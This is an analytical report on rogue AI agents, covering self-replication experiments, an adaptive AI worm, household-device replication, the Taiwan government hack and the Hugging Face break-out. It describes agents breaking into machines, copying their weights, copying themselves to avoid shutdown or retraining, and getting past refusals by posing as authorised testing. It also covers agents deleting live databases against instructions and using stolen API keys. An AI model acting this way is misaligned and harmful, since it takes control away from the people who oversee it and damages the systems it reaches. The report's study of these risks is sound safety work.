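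Agents have done no better at freelance work in the tests that Qu and colleagues cite. In 2025, leading agents completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of realistic freelance jobs. Today's best models would probably do better, but a sub-frontier agent would not run on one of them.

The nearest thing to a public trial is iLands, a platform that appeared in July 2026 and gives its agents limited budgets and reasons to earn more. Users have created about 80,000 active agents there, according to Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, a Greek news report. In September an agent called Pip emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for small paid jobs. After Shevlin posted the email online, Pip got one job worth $20 and another worth $50, the second for writing an account of its own existence. Newmoney attributes the second job to another user, while the Czech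 site SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* attributes it to Shevlin. The money from both jobs would rent an A100 for 36 hours. Pip probably got the jobs because its email was novel, and the novelty will wear off as more agents send them. Pip also had a company to host it, and iLands pauses agents that run out of credit.

The market in which agents buy services is also tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* (2026) counts 96,056 services with measured use and values 30 days of that use at $74,931, or 78 cents per service. The total would rent about 53 A100s for a month. The figure uses list prices rather than receipts, and it covers services that providers offer to agents, so it doesn't measure what a loose agent could earn elsewhere.

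Some agents have done better. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover a week's rent for an RTX 5090 ($121) but not for an A100 ($326), and the record covers only one week. They also cite a BBC article whose headline calls Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, a crypto millionaire. Most agents of this type depend on issuing meme coins, joke currencies that keep their value only while people are interested in them, and a single platform can end that income by changing its policy.

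Qu and colleagues respond to doubts that an agent could earn enough by arguing that it needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. This is a good answer to the claim that no agent could ever support itself. It is less convincing as an argument that agents could multiply, because a narrow field can support only a few copies before they start to undercut each other.

Crime may pay better than honest work. Hyperdimensional expects that competition will push pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence, and that many agents will turn to theft or extortion instead. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a small experiment in which two agents had to earn money on a simulated internet or "die". Neither earned anything. One kept to lawful methods, while the other gave a site an invented name, address and date of birth when asked for its real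 identity. Both suspected a simulation, so they might act differently on the real internet. The poor results from honest work don't rule out an agent that supports itself by fraud, though its victims and their banks would have good reason to look for it.

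## How open-weight models have done in replication tests

In 2025 researchers showed that open-weight models could copy themselves from one laboratory machine to another. In the first tests, the model already had access to the second machine. In a May 2026 test, the model had to break in first, and in a June 2026 test it also had to find its own targets in a small network. No agent in these tests attacked a stranger's machine or faced anyone trying to stop it.

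### The first tests, in 2025

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether an AI system could start a separate, working copy of itself on a second device it could already access. They gave each of 32 models the same simple harness, told it to replicate without explaining how, and let it try ten times. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and its agent software were both running on the second device and answering requests. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded.

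The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% for a model with 123 billion. These figures are rough because each model had only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 40% for one success and 40% to 89% for seven. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 unsuccessful models may also be able to replicate occasionally.

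OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own leading models could do only a few of the sub-tasks that replication requires. Yet in tests by Pan and colleagues, models that ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards copied themselves successfully. Pan and colleagues suspect that the harness makes a difference, and they complain that the companies described theirs too briefly for others to reproduce. The task probably matters too, because a model that already has access to a machine doesn't have to pay for it, open an account or break in.

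The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, also from 2025, covers more of those steps but tests them one at a time. Its tasks fall into four groups: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, with a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This scoring is generous, because an agent that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. Testing tasks separately also doesn't measure how errors add up across stages. An agent with a 50% chance at each of four stages would get through all four only about 6% of the time.

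The Fudan test required a model to make a complete copy of itself but left out the hardest ways of getting a machine. RepliBench included those but didn't require a model to combine the steps, so the same model could look very different on the two tests.

China's Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also tests self-replication separately from uncontrolled AI research. Its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), lists self-replication as one of seven areas of risk. The laboratory judges each area against "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which are levels of risk it considers intolerable. The 2026 edition keeps replication and AI research in separate chapters. A model could therefore raise concern about replication while doing poorly at AI research.

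### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether a model could both hack a machine and copy itself there without help in between. For most runs they set up two simulated machines on a GPU server. One held the agent and the model files, and the other ran a web application with a single planted weakness. The prompt named the target and instructed the agent to copy the model there, but the agent had to find the weakness itself. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

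The table gives results for the first target. The first two columns of results exclude runs in which the model refused, and the last counts refusals as failures. The Claude models copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Made a working copy | Working copies, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
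| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |

GPT-5.4 made a working copy in 12 of the 36 runs it did not refuse, the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B. It refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in 15% of all runs.

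Breaking in was usually easier than getting a copy running. Claude Opus 4 took over the target every time but almost never got a copy running. The open-weight models failed at different points. Qwen3.5-122B was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, so that the first wouldn't run out of context, but it did so in only 15 of the 30 runs in which it controlled the target. Qwen3.6-27B nearly always handed the copying to a second agent and moved the weights, but it failed to start the model in 11 of its last 27 runs.

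The results are only weak evidence that the 27-billion-parameter model is better at replication than the 122-billion-parameter one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 22% to 47% for the smaller model and from about 10% to 33% for the larger one, and the two models used different harnesses. But the smaller model, which can run on one A100, is not obviously worse than the larger one, which needs two H100s. That matters more than which model is better when estimating how many machines could host a copy.

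The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. Excluding refusals, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. If the steps are independent, an agent with one try at each would complete all three about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). The researchers avoided this problem by saving each successful copy and starting many new attempts from it. A rogue agent could also retry, but each failure would take time and give somebody another chance to notice it.

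In their best-known result, which did not rely on saved copies, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. Each copy passed on the original prompt and started the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it. This shows that copying can continue across ordinary commercial hosting without human help. The test was a single chain across machines the researchers had prepared, so it does not give a success rate.

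### A worm in a simulated company

A conventional computer worm carries a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, and fixing those weaknesses stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a worm could instead use a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reached. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. They ran the worm there 15 times, for seven days each time, without intervening.

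The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100. On average it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and put copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations. (The paper also says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the identified weaknesses.)

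When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker machines sent their questions to one of those machines, and switched to another if the first was busy or had disappeared. There could therefore be more working agents than copies of the model weights. This lets the worm use cheap devices that could not run the model themselves, but it still depends on its GPU machines. If defenders found and shut down all of those, the remaining copies would be unable to reason.

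Guan and colleagues had to build an elaborate harness to get these results. They think earlier tests underrated small models because such models know too few technical facts, even when they reason well enough. Their harness supplied relevant facts, kept notes and made the agent abandon approaches that had already failed. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and did not tune them for the task. A developer that tests an open-weight model with a simple harness before release may therefore find less ability than someone else can elicit from it a few months later.

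An old model can also stay dangerous for longer if it can look up new information. The worm exploited three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after its model's training data ended, because it could look up the published warnings.

The 62% figure would not carry over to a real company. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness, a density they call artificial, and installed no software to detect or block attacks. They also supplied the first agent with GPUs outside the network, assuming the worm had captured some earlier. However, they deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a criminal would give it one.

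Individual attacks often failed, but the worm spread because its copies kept returning to difficult machines until something worked. On a monitored network, a long series of failed break-ins is one of the things that would expose the worm. Without a test against active defenders, it is hard to tell how much the result depends on the lack of monitoring.

### Fifteen television boxes

All of these agents needed at least one proper GPU. Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an agent could do without one by spreading over cheap household devices. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, and published their results in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October. They ran three experiments, each on a separate part of the problem. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*,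 they acknowledge that nobody yet has "a full rogue replicator".

One experiment tested whether a capable model could run on such devices at all. The researchers linked 15 unbranded Android TV boxes and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, across them. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, none of the boxes had more than 4 GB of memory, so the model could not fit on one. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the boxes cost about $55 each and that the model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or a thousand tokens in about 43 minutes. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

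In another experiment, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, which ranged from small circuit boards to desktop computers. Centrum.cz reports that its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. Copies with identical weights can therefore avoid some of their predecessors' mistakes, which an ordinary worm cannot do.

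The third experiment tested whether an agent could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. NDTV reports that other models failed almost every time. The devices required no password, so the agent hardly had to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on real-world spread.

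GLM-5.2 is also larger than the models that the researchers expect to run on such devices. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. So none of the models could both complete the cycle and run comfortably on the devices, and the study, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, says that this gap has not yet closed.

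Even a successful replicator of this kind would be slow. Setup alone took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz. If every copy made one more in that time and none were lost, the larger model would need one to two months to multiply a thousandfold (ten doublings). Real growth would be slower, because finding targets and moving files also take time and some copies would disappear. Defenders would have far longer to react than in the Palisade tests, where a copy took less than an hour.

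#### How much computing power a large fleet would have

Anthropic also estimated what such agents could do with many more devices. Its example was Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hacked devices under criminal control) that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Kimwolf is ordinary malware and does not use a language model. According to Centrum.cz, a botnet of about that size could hold around 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100 chips. Dividing two million boxes into groups of 15 gives that number of copies.

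Renting forty H100s at Sarı's median prices would cost about $114,000 a month, which a small company or a successful criminal group could afford. Hijacking two million televisions would be a laborious way to get computing power alone. The fleet would be useful to an agent mainly because the televisions are in so many homes that nobody could turn them all off at once.

But each copy would be fragile. If people unplugged 1% of the boxes in a day, a copy spread over 15 of them would have a 14% chance of losing at least one. The copy would need spare boxes or a way to repair itself, and either would reduce the number of copies the fleet could hold.

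#### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". The forecast had been neither confirmed nor refuted by November, when La Nouvelle Tribune still called the danger theoretical.

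The prediction is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models "would be able to autonomously replicate by the end of 2026". But if the prediction comes true, a small model will have passed a simplified test that left the target machines open to it. It would still have to find and enter real devices, and run on them long enough to spread. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* is more careful and reports that broad autonomous spread isn't imminent.

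The Palisade tests provide some independent support for fast improvement at a fixed size. Qwen3.6-35B took control of its target in 81% of runs, against 36% for its predecessor of the same size. The gain in complete copies, from none in 25 runs to four in 31, is less certain. If the two models were equally good, the newer one would still get all four successes about 9% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, which is a good reason to want somebody else to repeat its experiments, but not to dismiss them.

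### Were the targets too soft?

The most obvious objection to these tests is that the machines were easy to break into. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who told The Guardian that the environments in the Palisade study were "like soft jelly in many cases". He considers the research valuable but thinks the results could look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring.

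Air and colleagues concede that their targets had one simple weakness each and lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that companies normally have. The applications also stored login details for the underlying server where an intruder could read them, which real applications rarely do. An attacker would normally need several more steps to get from the application to the server.

Their main reply is that the results are improving quickly. Within a year the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. They expect open-weight models to follow. But this does not answer O'Reilly's objection, because Opus 4 already broke into the target in every run. Almost all of the improvement from 6% to 81% came after the break-in, in moving the weights and getting the model to run. The trend is good evidence that models are getting better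 at copying, but not that they are getting better at breaking into well-defended machines, since the test contained none.

A better reply is that hacking skill is improving for other reasons. Air and colleagues cite work by the security company AISLE, which found that small open-weight models with a well-designed harness can match leading models on some hacking tasks. The Toronto worm supports this to some extent, because it exploited a wide range of known weaknesses and a few new ones. But neither result involves a defender who responds, so O'Reilly's point about monitoring stands.

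Monitoring might work particularly well here because copying involves a conspicuously large file transfer, followed by an unfamiliar program that occupies the GPU. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle but list several difficulties. Their agents moved the files in different ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders could not search for one fixed pattern. Companies that work with AI also move large models all the time. A copy takes an hour at most, while a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant put the median time to detect an intrusion at ten days.

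The first two difficulties are real, but mainly for companies that already run many models of their own. The ten-day figure is less persuasive because it covers intrusions in general. An agent that fills a company's GPU may be noticed sooner, since the people who use the machine will find it slow or full. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that "we're rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, according to Futurism. His group's experiments don't show this, because nobody in them tried to shut anything down.

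The objection is weaker against Anthropic's scenario. Households don't monitor their television boxes, and splitting a model across 15 devices means sending much less data to each one. There are also many poorly secured devices like these outside the laboratory. Centrum.cz reports that some of the boxes Kimwolf infected were shipped from the factory with a maintenance connection open to anyone, which is close to the condition that made access trivial in Anthropic's test.

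Machines with good GPUs can run a capable model at a useful speed, but they are scarce and expensive, and their owners have reason to watch them. An agent could instead use household devices, which are plentiful and badly protected, but a model that runs on them is slow and, for now, not good enough to complete the replication cycle. Weak replication doesn't require breaking into hardened targets, so the soft-target objection can't rule it out.

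### Ability and inclination

In the main tests, researchers either ordered the agents to replicate or built a worm designed to do it, so the results don't show what an agent would do without such an order.

Some of that evidence comes from experiments that put a model under pressure. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated job and let them discover a plan to shut them down. In some trials, the agent copied itself to another device without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a similar 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and their work was under strain. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35% to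 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

These results show that a model can choose to copy itself as a means to some other end, but not that it often would. In each case the researchers built a situation in which copying was possible and useful, and the low rate in Greenblatt's control condition suggests that the choice depends heavily on the situation. An agent can also use unexpected methods without wishing to replicate. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around an obstacle, and some of the Fudan agents shut down other programs that were in their way, but both were pursuing a goal that people had given them.

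Evidence from ordinary testing is more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in models' ability to replicate from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no spontaneous attempts. So far, greater ability has not brought an inclination to replicate. Air and colleagues worry that it might in future, because companies are training agents to pursue long tasks, and an agent that keeps running and controls more resources is more likely to finish one. This argument is reasonable but theoretical, and the experiments on replication ability neither support nor weaken it.

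Models can also refuse to replicate. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first target, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. Refusals would be an unreliable safeguard when rates vary this much, though they could still end a chain of replication, because every new copy has to agree to continue. They would do little to stop somebody who released an agent on purpose, since that person could first train the model not to refuse.

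## What loose agents have done so far and how much harm they could do

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have already stolen government records, wiped databases and broken into companies. But in the well-documented cases, a person or organisation was running the agents and could have switched them off, so none of these agents was rogue in the narrow sense. The cases still help in judging the danger because they involve real targets, unlike the replication tests, and give some idea of how quickly outsiders notice an agent doing damage.

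### The attack on Taiwan's government

The case closest to a deliberate release happened in July 2026. Over four days, a group of AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records, according to Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. The Israeli security company Dream found the agents' working files in an online archive and used them to reconstruct the operation. Dream didn't name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, whose Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack the next day.

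The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, a Russian news report that draws on Dream's analysis, reports that the system ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own task. They attacked in 12 waves, and the results of each wave shaped the plan for the next. The system first gave every suspected weakness a 50% chance of being real and revised the figure as evidence came in. It put extra effort into weaknesses above 70% and dropped those below 30%. When its methods stopped working, it searched vulnerability databases and published research for new ones. It also caught some of its own errors. In one case, it took a server's slow reply as proof of a weakness until repeat tests showed that a problem with sending email had caused the delay.

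The system also had limits. It found several possible flaws in sample code for the government's shared login system, but none led to a break-in. It got in through more ordinary failings, such as guessable passwords and web interfaces that required no login. It also placed a program on a government server but couldn't run it, because an additional login check blocked it. That failure matters for replication, because an agent has to run programs on a machine before it can start a copy of itself there. The attackers stole data and passwords, but there is no report that any agent installed itself on the government's systems.

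Accounts differ on how far the agents acted alone. Liu reports that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream more cautiously called the attack "near-autonomous" and stressed that such a system needs careful adjustment before it works. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry believes the hackers combined manual work with AI agents. It also quotes Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, saying "there's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

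The ministry and Thomas are probably closer to the truth than the experts Liu cites. The ministry had investigated the affected systems, while Dream, which sells defences against such attacks, declined to share its data with Reuters. Both accounts could still be true if people built the system and chose its targets, and the agents then carried out most of the attack. In that case the agents were tools, although their operator may have had very little to do during the four days.

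It is unclear whether the agents used an open-weight model. The underlying model remains unknown, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. Dream identified two open-source harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw, and found that up to eight agents could run at once. CyberScoop refers instead to open-source AI models, and TechRadar counts eight of them. A harness can send its requests to a closed model as easily as to an open one. The attackers got past the model's refusals by describing the work as authorised security testing, but this doesn't reveal which kind of model they used, since both kinds refuse such requests and both can be fooled. The operation is therefore good evidence of what people can do with free harnesses, but very weak evidence about open-weight models.

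In another case, the models are better documented. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an exposed server on which an operator had set up four agent tools. One was Hermes with a DeepSeek model. The others used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and a choice of Chinese models that included Qwen and GLM-5. The operator did not run any of the models on the server, but reached them over the internet through the suppliers' own services or an intermediary. Any supplier that noticed the misuse could have cut the operator off, but the other three tools would still have been ready to use. A text-file agent that lost its model supplier would also need to switch to another. In this case, a person had already set up the alternatives.

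Dream concluded from the Taiwan operation that the cost of a competent attack "has collapsed" while the cost of defence has not, Liu reports. The claim about attacks is plausible, though Dream gave no figures in the coverage. The claim about defence fits this case badly. An expert quoted by TechRadar said that the agents "invented nothing new", and 84 of the 85 stolen accounts opened an internal system because the government did not require a second proof of identity, a fairly cheap and familiar precaution.

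### Agents without enough supervision

Careless agents have caused more of the reported harm than attackers have. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined public reports of agents that went wrong. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those incidents, the agent was doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard.

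News reports often name a cause without testing it, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. They made two versions of each, identical except that one lacked the hazard blamed for the harm. In one incident, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The reported cause was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. With the shared database, current models wiped the live data in about half of the rebuilt sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the live data survived all 15 sessions.

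Across all the rebuilt incidents, agents based on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% without the hazard. Strong models make these mistakes too, so a developer can't prevent them just by holding back its most capable model.

OpenClaw makes it easier to leave an agent unattended. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents, describes it as a harness that connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, messaging channels and a scheduler. The scheduler matters most for abandonment, because it can start the agent's next task without a person asking. According to the study, small misunderstandings can grow into irreversible actions on a computer, even when the model is good at isolated tasks. Tom's Hardware, in its article on the Taiwan attack, mentions a simple example, in which an OpenClaw agent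 deleted an inbox at Meta.

In all of these examples, somebody was still using the agent and had a reason to notice the damage. An abandoned agent with working passwords could make the same mistakes with nobody watching. The best remedy Wang and colleagues tested was requiring the user to confirm risky actions. The models then caused no harm, but an abandoned agent has no user to ask. They also tried adding a warding to each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, which cut harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This could work without a user, but somebody has to know about the hazard beforehand.

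None of these reports describes an agent that kept running long after its owner lost interest. Such agents may be rare, or they may go unreported, since an agent that keeps answering messages until its hosting account runs out of money is unlikely to make the news.

### Break-outs from laboratories

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something much harder than the Taiwan attackers did. They combined several vulnerabilities, including one previously unknown, to get from an isolated test environment into Hugging Face's production database. Citing Hugging Face's timeline, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages,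 although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

These agents ran on frontier models, and OpenAI supplied their computing power throughout, so they didn't have to find, pay for or maintain machines that could hold their weights. OpenAI could also stop them all once it understood what was happening. Loose agents on an open-weight model would have to get their own computing power, but no single operator could stop them all.

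The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier OpenAI models encountered the same weakness in the test environment and gave up. The persistence needed for this attack was therefore new even among leading models. If open-weight models trail the leading models by six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates for Chinese models, they could show similar persistence in the first half of 2027.

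The agents needed no special skill to keep the attack going between sessions. Individual sessions were short, so the agents left information on public text-sharing and file-drop sites for later sessions to pick up. A much weaker agent could do this for free.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a similar case, in which thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Fortune (2026) reports that agents in the same case also searched the web for exposed API keys, which are passcodes that give software access to an online account, and used the ones they found. With a key to an account at a model supplier, a text-file agent could run at the account holder's expense, so it wouldn't need to earn money, at least until someone noticed the charges.

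### No confirmed self-sustaining population

Nobody has publicly confirmed a population of agents that keeps itself running on open-weight models without human help. By June 2026, the *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, an anonymous website that follows public evidence of agents acting alone, had recorded no "durable wild persistence" and no agent that had independently acquired new infrastructure. Two web searches on 4 December 2026 also found no confirmed case, but they did not cover news from November.

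This is less reassuring because people are not good at finding such agents. Outsiders found the agents on the German wiki because those agents had written in public. Within hours of the first report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases they used. According to Axios, he and other volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Many of the finds are small and lack independent confirmation. A researcher told Fortune that the agents had been active before and after the period covered in the original report.

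The volunteers could read what the agents had written, but on most of the new sites they couldn't tell who was running the agents. This makes rogue agents hard to identify, because posts from an agent that nobody controls could look the same as posts from a company's test, and only the company could confirm that the posts weren't its own. Axios reports that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

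An agent that keeps its notes on the machine it occupies would leave even less to find. The Taiwan operation came to light because Dream found its working files in an online archive in early July. Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July, and the public heard about the attack on 12 August. A more careful operator, or an agent that was not attacking a government, might have escaped attention for longer.

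Poor detection weakens the finding much more for small populations than for large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before looking for reports someone puts the chance that a self-sustaining population exists at 20%. If people would notice and report a large one 90% of the time, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 2%:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If people would report a small outbreak only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 17%, because the chance of no report in the formula is 0.8 instead of 0.1. So the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large outbreak, but almost no evidence against a few copies on neglected servers.

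A population that spread well would eventually expose itself by growing. If it doubled every five days, one copy would become more than a million in 100 days, and long before that the copies would be taking up machines that somebody wanted to use. A population that barely replaced its losses could stay hidden for much longer and would do less harm, but it could start to grow if its agents obtained a better model.

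### A botnet, or something that lasts

People who worry about AI disagree about how much attention weak agents deserve. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies give runaway AI research a higher priority than weak agents. The Guardian's *No one has done this in the wild* reports that security experts found the Palisade copying study interesting but not alarming. Page (2026), in *You can't patch your way out of it*, also found experts who saw no reason to panic over the Toronto worm.

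The strongest reason for this ranking is computing power. A company that automated its AI research could use a large part of its data centres for the work, and each improvement would carry over into its later models. Loose agents on household devices could do nothing comparable, since even two million hijacked television boxes would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips.

They would also run very slowly. If a model on a proper GPU produced 50 tokens a second, Zhou and Freeman's 15 linked boxes would need more than five days to produce as many tokens as it did in an hour.

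Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the best result in Anthropic's study was not self-replication in the full sense. GLM-5.2, which reached all eight simulated devices in most trials, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so its weights alone would fill the memory of at least 250 television boxes, which have at most 4 GB each. The smaller models could not complete the sequence even when they could ask a larger one for help. Tom's Hardware concludes that the threat doesn't really apply yet, which is a fair description of the present.

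Zhou and Freeman don't dispute these limits, but they write that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI*, 2026). They expect it to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be able to figure out by itself how unfamiliar devices work. Cybernews quotes their advice to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, share parts of this view, as does Clark, who expects agents to spread as far as the available computing power allows.

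Anthropic's researchers therefore sound more worried about weak replicators than a reader would expect from the company's policy. The two positions are consistent, because the policy covers Anthropic's own models and the researchers are worried about other people's. Even if a company is right to leave a danger out of its own release rules, the danger may not be small.

#### Adapting to unfamiliar machines

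This is the best-supported claim about what makes a replicator worse than an ordinary botnet. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on hardware as different as Apple computers, a Google AI chip and a small Nvidia circuit board. The Toronto worm worked out attacks for Linux, Windows and connected devices, and the system used against Taiwan looked up new methods when the old ones failed.

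But this evidence comes mostly from easy targets. Qwen3.5-9B already had access to the hardware it configured, and although the Taiwan system did a lot of research, it got in through guessable passwords and missing logins. For now, the ability to adapt seems to help agents less against well-defended machines than in using a wider variety of badly defended ones. That still matters a great deal for household devices, which come in many varieties and often have poor security.

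#### Improving with each new open model

An ordinary botnet improves when its operators update it, but a rogue agent could, in principle, download a better model by itself whenever someone published one. For a text-file agent, this might take little more than changing a setting, since the operator of the server that Unit 42 examined had several models available through similar tools. A population of agents could then become more dangerous without spreading to new machines.

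Upgrading would be harder for agents that carry their own weights. Such an agent has to choose a model that fits its hardware, download it, and hand over control without shutting itself down for good. The new model may also refuse the instructions it inherits, which could end that line of copies. But a large population could survive many failed upgrades. If one copy in ten upgraded successfully and then spread faster than the others, the upgraded copies would eventually outnumber the rest.

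None of the replication tests had an agent replace its own model with a better one. GLM-5.2 instead left a much weaker model on each device. The argument is sound within its limits, and rapid progress in small models makes it more worrying, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can upgrade its own model unaided.

#### Being hard to remove

No test of a replicating agent has included anyone trying to remove it, so there is no direct evidence on removal. Zhou and Freeman's argument that replicators lack a central point of control is reasonable. Criminals often control a botnet through a few servers, which the authorities can sometimes seize, whereas each copy of a replicator would carry its own instructions. But some designs are less robust because they depend on particular machines. The Toronto worm needed its GPU machines, and a replicator spread over 15 television boxes can fail when one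 household unplugs its box.

Suppose defenders remove 99% of a replicator's copies but leave open the weakness through which it spread. If the population doubles every five days, it will recover in about 33 days, because growing a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings. If the defenders also close the weakness on enough machines, each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, and the remaining copies die out without further effort. So a replicator would be hard to remove mainly from machines that nobody can repair, such as cheap television boxes whose makers may never issue an update.

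#### How bad it could get

Computing power is a poor measure of some kinds of harm. Criminals use botnets to flood websites with traffic, which depends on the number of connections and hardly at all on how well the devices can reason. Cybernews reports that one botnet, Kimwolf, briefly ranked above Google in a chart of the most popular websites. A weak replicator of that size might do similar damage for longer. The damage would be serious but familiar, and far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses that OpenAI calls severe harm.

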